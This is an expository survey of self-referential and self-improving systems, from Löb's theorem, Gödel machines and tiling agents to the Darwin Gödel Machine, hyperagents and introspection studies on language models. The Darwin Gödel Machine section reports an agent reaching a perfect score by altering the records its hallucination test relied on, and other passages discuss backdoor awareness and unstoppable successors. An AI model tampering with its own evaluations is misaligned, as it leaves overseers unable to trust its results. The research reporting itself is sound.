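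Buono's proof contains several errors. He claims that a finite system with a representation of itself would contain an infinite hierarchy of levels, but a quine represents itself in a single line, and the Gödel numbering his argument depends on also gives a system a finite representation of itself. He also argues that because a system's rules act on terms, no derivation can reach a conclusion about the rules as a whole. His example has two rules for addition, one for terms that begin with 0 and one for terms that begin with "the next number after". Neither rule applies to a + b, where a and b are new symbols. The two rules cannot express this fact because they cannot express any statement about rules, but a theory of arithmetic can encode both rules as numbers, compare each with a + b, and prove that neither applies. Finally, he treats derivability as decidable because a machine can list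 all derivations. The list confirms that a sentence is derivable once the sentence appears, but until then it does not show whether the sentence will appear later.

His remaining result is that a consistent theory cannot prove G, which Gödel had already shown. The distinction between originating and understanding doesn't change this, because supplying G as an axiom produces a different theory with its own unprovable sentence.

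A consistent theory that proves Con → ¬□Con cannot drop the condition, because it cannot prove Con. An outside observer can drop it only by establishing that the theory is consistent, and any formal theory she uses to do so is subject to the same theorem. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that human minds surpass machines because people can see that G is true. But people can see this only if they know that the theory is consistent, and the theory itself proves Con → G.

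A consistent theory can prove that it is inconsistent. If arithmetic is consistent, it does not prove Con, the sentence that expresses its consistency, so adding ¬Con as an axiom creates no contradiction. The enlarged theory proves its own inconsistency, and no derivation within it can refute this false conclusion.

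## Trusting a rewritten version of oneself

Doyle's solver could fall back on a slower plan when a compiled procedure failed, but a program that rewrites its whole text may have no older plan left. Schmidhuber (2003) therefore proposed a stricter rule in *Gödel Machines*, that a program rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. But the rewritten program will also act on proofs, and Löb's theorem limits how far the original can rely on them.

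### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine is a computer that runs for some number of steps, called its lifetime, and collects rewards from its environment. Its software starts with two parts that share the processor. One is an ordinary problem solver, which might steer a robot. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it would be beneficial. When the searcher finds both, the new program takes over and may rewrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

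"Beneficial" is defined by a utility function, u, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life. The proofs start from six kinds of axioms:

- hardware axioms, which specify how each instruction changes the memory;
- reward axioms, which specify what each instruction costs and which inputs count as rewards;
- environment axioms, which state whatever the designers know about how the world reacts;
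- the usual axioms of arithmetic, probability and text handling;
- axioms that describe the initial contents of the memory, including the initial program;
- axioms that define u.

The initial program can contain its own description, as a quine does, which gives it static self-knowledge. For dynamic self-knowledge, the searcher has an instruction that reads part of the current memory and adds the result to the proof as a theorem with a time attached. If the searcher uses it at step 7,770,000, it might add the theorem that bits 6 to 9 held 1001 at step 7,775,555. In the steps between, the instruction prepares for the reading, for example by checking that the bits will not change while it reads them, and it adds nothing if they would. The searcher can sometimes deduce such values from the code instead, but it can neither read nor deduce others, which reminded Schmidhuber of Heisenberg's uncertainty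 principle.

The searcher is looking for a target theorem, which has the form

u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t).

The time t is slightly in the future, because it takes the machine a while to check the theorem and prepare the switch.

Suppose the machine can expect 100 units of reward if it never changes, and 150 if it switches to a program that the searcher has just found. This difference alone doesn't justify switching, because the searcher would otherwise keep running and may find something better. If the expected reward from continuing the search is 170, the target theorem is false and the machine should wait.

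### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that whenever the machine switches to a new program, starting that program has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This holds for any utility function expressible in the axioms, provided they are consistent. The proof is that the option of not switching includes every alternative the searcher might find later, so the target theorem is already a comparison between the new program and all of them.

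Schmidhuber gave a similar answer when asked what would stop later rewrites from being destructive. The machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful, taking into account all the later rewrites it leads to. It can change its utility function, but only if the change is an improvement according to the old function.

A machine's proof that it should switch to a new version of itself guarantees a good switch only if its axioms are true as well as consistent. For example, axioms stating that a lever gives 3 units of reward can be consistent even if the lever gives none. A machine that reasons from them may prove that it should give up everything else and pull the lever.

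The theorem doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever switch. Schmidhuber points out that one can construct environments in which the machine could never prove a target theorem. Even when a proof exists, the search may take too long. The initial searcher tries programs that generate proofs, and it gives shorter programs more time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a given 20-instruction program gets about one part in 10²⁰ of that time. If that program needs 1,000 steps to produce the proof, the whole search takes around 10²³ steps, or about three million years at a billion steps a second. Schmidhuber's answer is that the machine can speed up its searcher too, but it still has to find the first improvement at the original speed.

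### Sleight

In 2013, Bas Steunebrink, a postdoctoral researcher in Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, was trying to build a Gödel machine. He described Sleight, the platform he had written for it, in the MIRI interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Sleight translates programs from Scheme and runs them on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a processor. Code running on the virtual machine can read and change the machine's internal state, including the stack of unfinished calls and the value of every variable. Sleight also stores all code in variables, so a program can read its own source. A process can easily cripple itself, or inspect and alter another process, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

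Steunebrink wanted programs to be able to choose when to inspect themselves. He imagined a machine that works all day and gets access to its own registers at 2 a.m. every night. It can change anything, but it can't choose when it gets access. Sleight divides its work into very small blocks and allows an interruption between any two. On an average desktop computer of the time, this gave a program about 50 million opportunities a second to start inspecting itself.

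Sleight has a single interpreter and a stack of saved interpreter states instead of a tower of interpreters. The stack is the metacontinuation also used in the languages Brown and Blond. Steunebrink called this design a "reflective bungalow". He disliked the infinite tower even as an ideal, because if every level has another level behind it, the rules of the whole machine are either circular or have no foundation.

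By default, inspecting a process in Sleight stops it. A program can resume the process immediately and keep a pointer to its live state. A program that does this to itself can observe its own state changing as a result of the observation. It can instead take a copy of the state, which does not change but soon becomes out of date. Live inspection breaks the normal assumption of automated theorem provers that data will not change while they reason about it.

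A program that edits its live code may disable itself with no way to recover. It can instead leave the original intact and build a successor, the program that results when a system rewrites or replaces itself. But Steunebrink noted that a flawed and powerful successor may be impossible to stop.

He considered the problem of self-inspection solved. Most of the reasoning part was still missing. He was working on a description of Sleight's rules inside a program that Sleight runs, as the hardware axioms require. It was unclear how well existing theorem provers would cope with proofs about running code that contains the prover itself and has limited time and memory. He also mentioned Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical hurdle. He was not optimistic that anyone could simply start such a machine and wait for it to improve, and he expected that people would have to test and correct it as it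 grew, as schools do with children. (A much later system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, gives up the proofs and tests each rewrite instead.)

### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the hurdle in a 2013 MIRI draft on what they called tiling agents. An agent tiles if it can approve a successor of its own kind, which can approve another, and so on, like tiles across a floor.

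Imagine a delivery robot that crosses a bridge only if it has proved, in a formal theory T, that the bridge will hold. It could build a faster robot that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. The new robot, the child, will meet bridges that the first robot, the parent, has never seen. The parent also acts only on proofs, so it must first prove that the child will be safe. Its reasoning goes like this, where □ means "T proves":

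1. The parent reads the child's program and sees that its wheels turn only after it has found a proof. So for every bridge b, if the child crosses b, then □(b holds).
2. To approve the child, the parent needs a stronger statement: for every bridge b, if the child crosses b, then b holds.
3. The missing link is □(b holds) → (b holds).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this link only for bridges that T already proves will hold.

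The parent therefore cannot approve the child in general. It could approve a child that only crosses bridges on a list the parent has checked, but then the child would have nothing left to work out. This limit holds even if the parent has verified every line of the child's program. For the same reason, the parent has no proof that its own future crossings will be safe.

The parent could avoid the missing link if it could predict exactly what the child will do. But a child that is useful because it is more capable is also hard to predict. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, MIRI, 2015) examines how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The name refers to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought that authors could not convincingly write characters much cleverer than themselves.

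Arbital's *Vingean reflection* illustrates the idea with the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its exact moves, but they understood how it searched, so they had good reason to believe it was trying to win. In the same way, the parent should prove statements about every bridge the child crosses, without having to work out which bridges those are.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes another difficulty, which would remain even if the parent could trust T. An agent that cannot specify its goals exactly will find it hard to guarantee that a more intelligent successor will pursue them, even if the successor is not malicious.

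### Where the obstacle affects the Gödel machine

A Gödel machine can make some rewrites to itself without trusting later proofs. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial problem solver begins with a long set-up phase that yields no reward, while the best behaviour is to keep pressing a lever. The new program presses the lever and never searches for proofs again, so its value does not depend on what any proof searcher might prove. The machine also has to show that not switching is worse, which is easy if nothing yields more reward than pressing the lever.

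Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher. But the main benefit of a faster searcher is that it finds later rewrites sooner, which is harmful if those rewrites are bad. The machine can tell in advance only that the searcher will have proved a target theorem, A, for each later rewrite. It therefore needs □A → A for a theorem it has not found yet, which is the same missing link the robot faces.

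The machine can do a little better with proofs of limited length. For any particular sentence A and any fixed limit, such as a million symbols, arithmetic can prove that if A has a proof within the limit, then A is true. Either such a proof exists and establishes A, or a finite calculation shows that no text within the limit is a proof of A. But checking all those texts takes longer than the search the rewrite was meant to speed up.

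So the optimality theorem still holds, because it only concerns switches that the machine has proved worthwhile. But the obstacle reduces the number of such switches, and it may rule out the most important ones, those that improve the machine's own reasoning. Schmidhuber argued that Gödel's limits should not worry us, because people can't do much with an improvement that has no proof either. The faster searcher is a hard case for this argument, because people who believe the axioms are true have good reason to approve it, but the machine cannot derive that reason from the axioms.

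### Theories that trust other theories

One way around this problem is to let the parent use a stronger theory than the child. Let T₀ be arithmetic, and let T₁ be T₀ with the added principle that whatever T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and so on. A robot that uses T₃ can approve a child that uses T₂, and so on down to T₀. The robot that uses T₀ can't approve a successor this way, because the series has no weaker theory. Starting with a higher theory allows more generations, but the chain still ends. This is true even if the series continues past all the finite numbers, because any descending sequence of such levels is finite. Each child is also a weaker reasoner than its parent. For example, T₁ can prove that T₀ is consistent, which T₀ itself can't do.

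If trust ran in the other direction, with every theory trusting the next one up, the series would never end and no child would be weaker than its parent, but the lowest theory would be inconsistent. The theories all have the same form, so the lowest one could prove that its own proofs also work one level up. Since it trusts that level, it would then trust itself, which makes it inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

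Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired this scheme by having theory n trust theory n + 1 only if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in set theory. If set theory is consistent, a calculation can confirm this condition for any particular n, so each theory trusts the next. But the lowest theory cannot prove that the condition holds for all n, so it can no longer move its proofs up a level. It can also prove that it would contradict itself if the condition always held. Strangely, it therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and so that set theory is inconsistent.

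Their other scheme lets parent and child use the same theory. The theory contains a symbol k that stands for an unspecified whole number. The new principle is that if k is above 0 and the theory proves A, then A holds with k − 1 in place of k. Suppose the child proves that a bridge will hold for the next k days. If k is above 0, the parent may conclude that it will hold for the next k − 1 days. Each approval shortens the guarantee by one day, but the theory is consistent whatever value k has, so the guarantee can be as long as one likes. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered both schemes as technical results, since it is hard to say what k should mean to a real agent.

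An agent that trusts its successors too much has the opposite problem, which Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button eventually, and accepts any plan it has proved will achieve this. On Monday it considers leaving the job to Tuesday's version of itself. That version will either press the button or find a proof that someone will press it later. Monday's agent trusts such proofs, so it concludes that someone will press the button and does nothing. Tuesday's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. Descending theories prevent this because the chain of trust eventually runs out, so the agents cannot put the job off forever.

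Other researchers have changed the logic of knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics. The paper presents two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency and are meant to be realistic models of human-like knowledge and belief. Löb's theorem needs three rules, which correspond to the derivability conditions, so a logic that keeps self-referential sentences must restrict at least one of these rules to avoid the theorem.

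### Checking the successor's proofs

A parent doesn't have to trust its child's proofs if it can check them. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, suggests letting the child think but not act. In the bridge example, the child would search for proofs and hand them to the parent. The parent would check each one, which is usually much quicker than finding it, and would then have its own proof that the bridge will hold. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean that some parts of its code are off limits. The drawback is that having to check everything the child wants to do limits how fast the pair can work.

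The Milawa theorem prover, which Jared Davis described in his 2009 dissertation at the University of Texas, goes further by replacing the checker. It starts with a small proof checker that accepts only the most basic logical steps. Proofs made of such steps are enormously long. A user can therefore write a new checker that accepts larger steps, such as a whole algebraic simplification. Before Milawa adopts it, the old checker must accept a proof of this statement:

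If the new checker accepts a proof of A, then A has a proof in the original system.

Milawa then uses the new checker, which can help to verify a more powerful one, and so on through a series.

Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because the statement concludes that A has a proof, not that A is true. Milawa is meant to accept only sentences that are provable in the original system, so nobody has to show inside Milawa that provable sentences are true. The robot could do the same if its goal were to cross only bridges that T proves will hold. It could prove that the child shares this goal, because that was the first step of its reasoning. The obstacle arises because the robot's actual goal is to cross only bridges that will hold.

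Milawa is a real example of software that replaces the program it reasons with after proving that the replacement is safe. A new checker can make proofs shorter but can never accept a sentence that was not already provable, and the user still has to trust the original system. Magnus Myreen and Davis later used a different theorem prover, HOL4, to show that Milawa is sound, down to the machine code that runs it. The user then has to trust HOL4 instead, as one would expect from Gödel's second theorem.

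*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) combines proof checking with a reflective tower. The rule for applying functions is data at the level above the user's program, so the program can replace it. The system accepts a replacement only with a proof that the new rule is a conservative extension, meaning that it adds new behaviour without changing existing behaviour. The kernel of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, checks the proof.

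In Amin's example, a program changes the rule so that applying a number means multiplying by it. `(2 3 4)` then gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The gate accepts this change but rejects one that doubles every numerical result, because `(+ 1 2)` would then give 6. A person, a language model or a search program can propose the changes, since nobody has to trust the proposer.

A program in Amin's tower can also change the conditions that a gate imposes, but only through the gate one level up. It therefore has more freedom than a machine with one fixed gate. The Lean kernel remains trusted throughout, so no level has to prove that its own proof checker is sound. Amin leaves open which combinations of system and gate are impossible in principle, and what general laws still hold for programs that can change their interpreter in this way.

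### Self-trust without certainty

People trust their future judgement without a proof that it will be right. If you expect that studying a bridge next week will lead you to decide it is probably safe, you can take that into account now. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for this kind of probabilistic reasoning, which suggested another way around the obstacle.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed the idea of a logical inductor, a program that assigns probabilities to logical and mathematical sentences and revises them day by day as it has more time to calculate. Imagined traders buy and sell bets at the odds these probabilities set. No trading strategy that a computer can carry out efficiently may earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If the inductor kept making the same kind of mistake, a trader could exploit it forever,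 so the inductor must eventually stop making that kind of mistake.

One consequence is a form of self-trust. If the inductor conditions on giving some sentence a probability above 0.9 in a year's time, it gives that sentence a probability of at least about 0.9 today. This doesn't require predicting its later calculations, so the trust is Vingean in the sense of Fallenstein and Soares. It doesn't require □A → A either, because it doesn't imply that every sentence given a probability above 0.9 is true. A logical inductor for arithmetic also becomes increasingly confident that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction below a given length, even when the limit on length grows quickly.

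These results hold in the long run. They set no limit on how long the inductor's trust in itself takes to become accurate to within, say, one per cent, and its early probabilities can be almost anything. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use. The most important limitation is that this kind of self-trust is about beliefs, and a robot deciding whether to build a successor also needs a way to choose actions.

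### Tiling for agents that weigh outcomes

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) worked on that missing part in *Understanding Trust*. They replaced the rule "act only on proofs" with "choose the action with the highest expected utility", and asked when such an agent would have no incentive to modify itself. They aimed to find safety properties that an AI system would have no incentive to remove.

Many agents of this kind have a reason to modify themselves, which Demski and colleagues illustrate with a standard puzzle. A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being an agent that pays is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, paying just costs $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation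 refuses. If that agent could rewrite itself before the toss, it would make itself pay after heads.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason. An updateless agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it knew its situation, so it pays the $10 without needing a rewrite.

Demski and colleagues first considered an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations at once. They assumed that the environment is fair, meaning that utility depends on how the agent behaves and not on how it computes its choices. The agent then never strictly prefers to modify itself, because it could choose the same behavior without doing so. Planning everything in advance makes the proof simple, since the agent never has to trust a later decision, but it violates the Vingean principle.

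A more realistic agent chooses one action at a time, but then it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a green and a red button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. Pressing green both times pays $10, pressing red both times pays $5, and pressing one of each pays nothing. If it assigns an 80 per cent probability to its other choice being red, pressing red has an expected value of $4 and pressing green only $2. It therefore presses red, although pressing green both times would pay more, and it would choose to rewrite itself to avoid this.

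Their main theorem concerns this second kind of agent, and it needs five assumptions:

- The environment is fair in a more detailed sense: a self-modification is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way without it.
- Each self-modification changes the response to only one other situation and cannot set off further modifications.
- There are no coordination problems like the one with the buttons.
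- The agent knows that it will follow its decision rule later, though not which action the rule will select.
- The agent values whatever the rule will select at least as highly as the best specific option it can evaluate now.

Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It can still be indifferent, so the theorem does not rule out self-modification.

Demski and colleagues single out the last assumption as too strong and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. It is like knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent also has to assign probabilities to its own probabilities, which needs something like the 2013 scheme of Christiano and his co-authors to avoid paradox. The model also leaves out the Gödel machine's main reason for rewriting itself. The model's agent already finds the best action however long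 the calculation takes, so it would gain nothing from a faster version of itself.

Daily Alignment's *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of research notes, relaxes the last assumption. If the agent undervalues its future choice by at most ε, then no self-modification looks better to it by more than ε. For the agent to eventually trust itself fully, ε would have to shrink to zero as it learns, uniformly across all the modifications it could make.

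A logical inductor seems a natural way to achieve this, since its estimates of its own later beliefs improve with time. But its early probabilities are nearly arbitrary, and an updateless agent acts on the commitments it would have made at the start, so it would keep relying on those early probabilities. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had learned from its later calculations whenever that benefits it. They have suggested extra conditions on logical inductors that might produce this behaviour, and conjecture that some version of these conditions would lead to a more realistic tiling theorem.

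## Self-models in language-model systems

The agents in MIRI's theorems change themselves only when a proof or an exact calculation supports the change. Researchers have since built programs that rewrite themselves by trial and error, using large language models to write the new code.

Each of these systems, called an agent, consists of a language model and a scaffold. The language model is a fixed calculation that takes a text and gives a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine the model's behaviour. The scaffold is ordinary code that sends the model text, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results.

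The scaffold and the weights allow very different self-models. The scaffold is a program text, so an agent with access to the file can read, edit and run it. The weights are also data, but a list of them is nearly useless as a text. Llama-70B, a model from Meta, has about 70 billion weights, which would fill 280 billion characters at four characters each. That is far more than the model can take in at once, and a single weight has no meaning on its own. A model must therefore have learned anything it can report about its own processing.

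### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent modify its own scaffold. They thought that the proofs Schmidhuber's machine requires were impossible in practice for most changes. For example, a new testing tool may help one model and confuse another, and nobody can derive the outcome from axioms. They therefore tested each change.

The first agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed the same throughout. It had one tool for running commands and another for viewing files or overwriting them entirely. An archive starts with only this agent and grows as follows.

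1. The system picks a parent from the archive. A high score raises an agent's chances and existing children lower them, but no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. An analysis of the parent's code and of the logs from its earlier tests produces a proposal for one new feature.
3. The parent receives the proposal as a programming task and carries it out on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts problems from a benchmark, a standard set of tasks with automatic tests. It starts with ten and gets more if it does well.
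5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The rule for picking parents favours agents with fewer children. If an agent's chance of being picked were proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of children, the system would pick a childless agent that scores 30 per cent three times as often as one that scores 40 per cent and has three children. This helped in practice, as the best agent's line of descent included two drops in score.

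After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real Python projects, up from 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One useful change gave the agent a command that replaces an exact piece of text and fails if the text is missing or occurs more than once. Another made the agent attempt a problem several times and use a model to pick the best attempt.

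The evolved scaffold also outperformed the first one when run with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first scaffold solved 19 per cent of 200 SWE-bench problems and the evolved one solved 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the gain was smaller, from 23 to 33 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (2026) — a secondary analysis that did not repeat the runs — tabulates their results, shown here beside the first agent's scores:

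| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot, 50 problems |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| First agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, only the latest working version | 23% | 14% |

Of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, 19 did not require improved agents to do the editing. The other 11 are the best estimate of what self-reference contributed, though a score near 50 per cent on 200 problems has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The archive was the most valuable component, since removing it lowered the score by 27 points, but it belongs to a fixed outer program and is not part of the self that the agents can edit.

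*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that scores on SWE-bench Verified can differ by up to 29.8 points between scaffolds around the same model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's overall gain is about that large, so one can explain it as the result of an automatic search for a better scaffold.

The agents have a complete static self-model of the scaffold and can run parts of it to test them. The logs add a record of past behaviour. But an edit takes effect only in the child, and the model's processing stays hidden. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) makes the same division, treating the code and archive as changeable state and calls to the model as an outside resource. If that resource is fixed, an ordinary program with the same access could simulate the whole process, including every edit. As with Case's self-modelling programs, self-reference helps find a good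 program but does not extend what is computable.

### What the tests miss

A benchmark score shows how well an agent does on some problems now, whereas the Gödel machine's target theorem takes later rewrites into account.

A test can also fail to measure what its designers care about. In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they stopped the model from claiming to have run commands that it had not. One variant reached a perfect score after two modifications without solving the problem, because it had altered the records the test relied on. This happened more often when the agents could see the checking code. Requiring proof would not have prevented it, because a Gödel machine whose utility function was the test score could prove that the same change was beneficial.

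Another weakness is that the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents on the assumption that a better coder is also better at improving its own code. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's benchmark score and its potential for further self-improvement do not match well. Their system scores an agent by the pooled success rate of the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 6 of 10 problems but its descendants solve only 10 of 40, while B solves 4 of 10 and its descendants solve 26 of 40. The pooled rates are 16/50, or 32 per cent, for A and 30/50, or 60 per cent, for B, so the system favours modifying B.

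*Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), which surveys such systems, reports a theorem that, under certain assumptions, a system that had this measure's true value for every agent could simulate the Gödel machine. A real system can only estimate the value from the descendants it has already built and tested, so the difficulty becomes predicting how a family of programs will develop rather than finding proofs.

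### Changing the procedure for change

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the procedure that turns test logs into proposals, and the agents cannot change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes this procedure editable. A hyperagent is a single program with one part that solves tasks and another part that modifies the whole program, including the modifying part itself. Editing the procedure matters most outside programming, where skill at the task may not help an agent rewrite code.

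On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, roughly as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. They also learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers. Their median accuracy on held-out papers, not used in the search, rose from 0 to 71 per cent. The zero is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. The original Darwin Gödel Machine stayed at a median of 0 on this task. A hand-adapted version reached 59 per cent, which was not a statistically significant difference from the hyperagents' score.

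Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the modifying part had become better at producing task solvers. They moved hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical Olympiad problems. They froze the modifying part and used it to produce new task solvers for 50 rounds. The evolved modifier raised accuracy from 0 to 63 per cent, while the original one had a median gain of 0. Moving only the evolved modifier gave 62 points, and moving only the evolved task solver gave 10.

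This is good evidence that the procedure itself had improved. But a fresh hyperagent that could keep modifying itself reached 61 per cent after 200 rounds, compared with 64 per cent for the transferred ones. That difference could be due to chance. The earlier experience seems to have saved time more than it raised the final level.

Some hyperagents also wrote themselves a memory. One entry recorded that accuracy on paper review had fallen from 61 to 52 per cent, that the latest version accepted 94 per cent of papers, and that an earlier change had overcorrected. The next modification set stricter criteria. Doyle had wanted his solver to keep and use similar records, but of the steps of one run rather than whole generations of a program. The method for choosing parents and the tests remained fixed in the main experiments, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating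 improvement.

Other systems change while they work. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which replaces parts of its own code as it runs, and Live-SWE-Agent, which develops new tools during a task. These edits affect the process making the edits, so both systems come closer to a causal connection in Smith's sense, but again only for the scaffold.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) lets part of the evaluation evolve too. The system improves a code reviewer alongside the coder. One reviewer stays frozen for a period and grades every coder. A challenger then replaces it only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers. After a replacement, the system erases all scores that depended on the old reviewer. On DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, the resulting coder solved 82.1 per cent of held-out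 problems, compared with 75 per cent for a coder from a search with fixed evaluators. Both used GPT-6 Astra at low effort, which solved 68.8 per cent in a standard scaffold.

The fixed examples keep the coder and reviewer from drifting together towards a standard of their own. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), by contrast, does not use new agents' benchmark results to decide which changes to keep, though the agents can still run ordinary tests while they work on a problem.

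### Predicting and describing one's own behaviour

None of these systems needs a model with information about its own weights. To test whether models have such information, researchers have to rule out the simpler explanation that a model's descriptions of itself repeat what people have written about language models.

In an influential 2024 test, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict features of its own answers to questions it had not yet been asked, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They then trained a second model to make the same predictions from records of the first one's behaviour. If the first model's knowledge of itself came only from such records, the second should have predicted its behaviour equally well. The second did significantly worse on behaviour that neither had seen in training, so the first model seemed to be using information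 that the records lacked.

The first model also continued to predict itself accurately after further training had changed its behaviour, as one would expect of a self-model that follows the system it describes. But the method worked only on simple tasks, and the results do not show how the model makes its predictions. It might use a form of self-simulation, working out part of the answer it would give and reporting a feature of that answer, or it might have learned a shortcut.

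Later work has disputed this privileged access. In their preprint on introspection in language models, Zhang and colleagues (not the Darwin Gödel Machine group) review a 2025 study in which Song and colleagues compared the probabilities that 21 models give to sentences with the models' answers to direct questions about language. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than its general similarity to other models would predict. Another study found that models could estimate their temperature, a setting that controls how random their output is, but could estimate another model's equally well. These results do not directly contradict Binder's, since models may be able to learn to predict themselves on some tasks but not on others.

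Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can describe tendencies they acquired in training. They trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky options, without any description of it. When asked about themselves, the models correctly described their attitude to risk. Models trained to write insecure code reported that their code was insecure. Some models could also identify that they had a backdoor, a hidden trigger that switches on unusual behaviour, but by default they could not state the trigger.

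This is static self-knowledge that the models did not get by reading a description. Training a model on a thousand risky choices changes its weights, which affects both its choices and its answers about itself. This may be the full explanation, since a model that training has shifted towards the general character of a risk-taker will describe itself as one whether or not it has examined anything. That makes little difference under Minsky's definition of a model, because the answers are correct. But such a self-model will probably work only for tendencies that people commonly have words for.

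### Detecting a change in one's own activations

While a model processes text, it computes many intermediate numbers called activations. These correspond roughly to the state of a running program, so a model's knowledge of them would be dynamic self-knowledge. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested models for such knowledge in 2025, in work that appears as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

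The method, concept injection, begins with a pattern of activations that represents a known concept. The experimenter tells the model that someone may insert "thoughts" into its activations, then adds the pattern on some trials but not others, asking each time whether the model notices anything. The pattern for text in capital letters, for example, led Claude Opus 4.1 to report an injected thought and identify it. The model reported the thought before the concept had influenced any of its output, so it could not have inferred the injection by reading its own text. Lindsey warned that other details in these reports may be invented.

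Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20 per cent of injections and raised almost no false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, they would report about 20 injections, nearly all correctly. A report is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but silence is very weak evidence against one, because about 80 of the roughly 180 silent trials would contain an injection.

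Researchers soon repeated the experiment on models whose weights are public. In 2025, Vogel found detection in a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found it in larger models too, but the results depended heavily on the prompt. Llama-70B's accuracy was 75.2 per cent without a background document and 37.9 per cent with one that presented introspection favourably. Information about introspection had the opposite effect on Qwen.

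An injection could also make a model more inclined to answer yes. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) controlled for a general bias toward yes and for a bias specific to questions about injection. The paper confirmed that the effect is very sensitive to the prompt and revised the researchers' own earlier interpretation of one control, but it still found some evidence of introspection beyond what the biases explain.

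What the models detect is less clear. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes evidence from Lederman and Mahowald that detecting an injection and identifying the concept are separate processes, and that models often detect an anomaly but make up its content. Lederman and Mahowald also examined whether a model might detect only that the text in its context is unlikely given its altered activations. *Latent Introspection* cites a related criticism, that models cannot reliably distinguish a change in their activations from a comparable change in the input. A model that detects only that something is unusual has a much poorer self-model than one that can locate the disturbance and identify what it represents.

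Even so, the detection responds to the model's state at that moment, which no description of its code or habits would contain. It is also far less reliable than the environment a reflective procedure receives in 3-Lisp. And a model may be able to detect its state without being able to control it. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to detect injections still could not resist their influence.

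### The proposed introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues argue in the same July 2026 preprint that findings like these reflect a threshold. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it can, from the start, simulate its own program, evaluate the result and change the program's text accordingly. They expect systems below the threshold to accumulate errors, by analogy with von Neumann's critical size for machines that build other machines.

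The preprint reviews other people's experiments and reports no measurements of its own. It concludes that current models have partial knowledge of their abilities, weak self-simulation, unreliable detection of their own errors and shallow self-modification. It offers no scale for locating a system relative to the threshold, so the case for a threshold depends on its formal argument.

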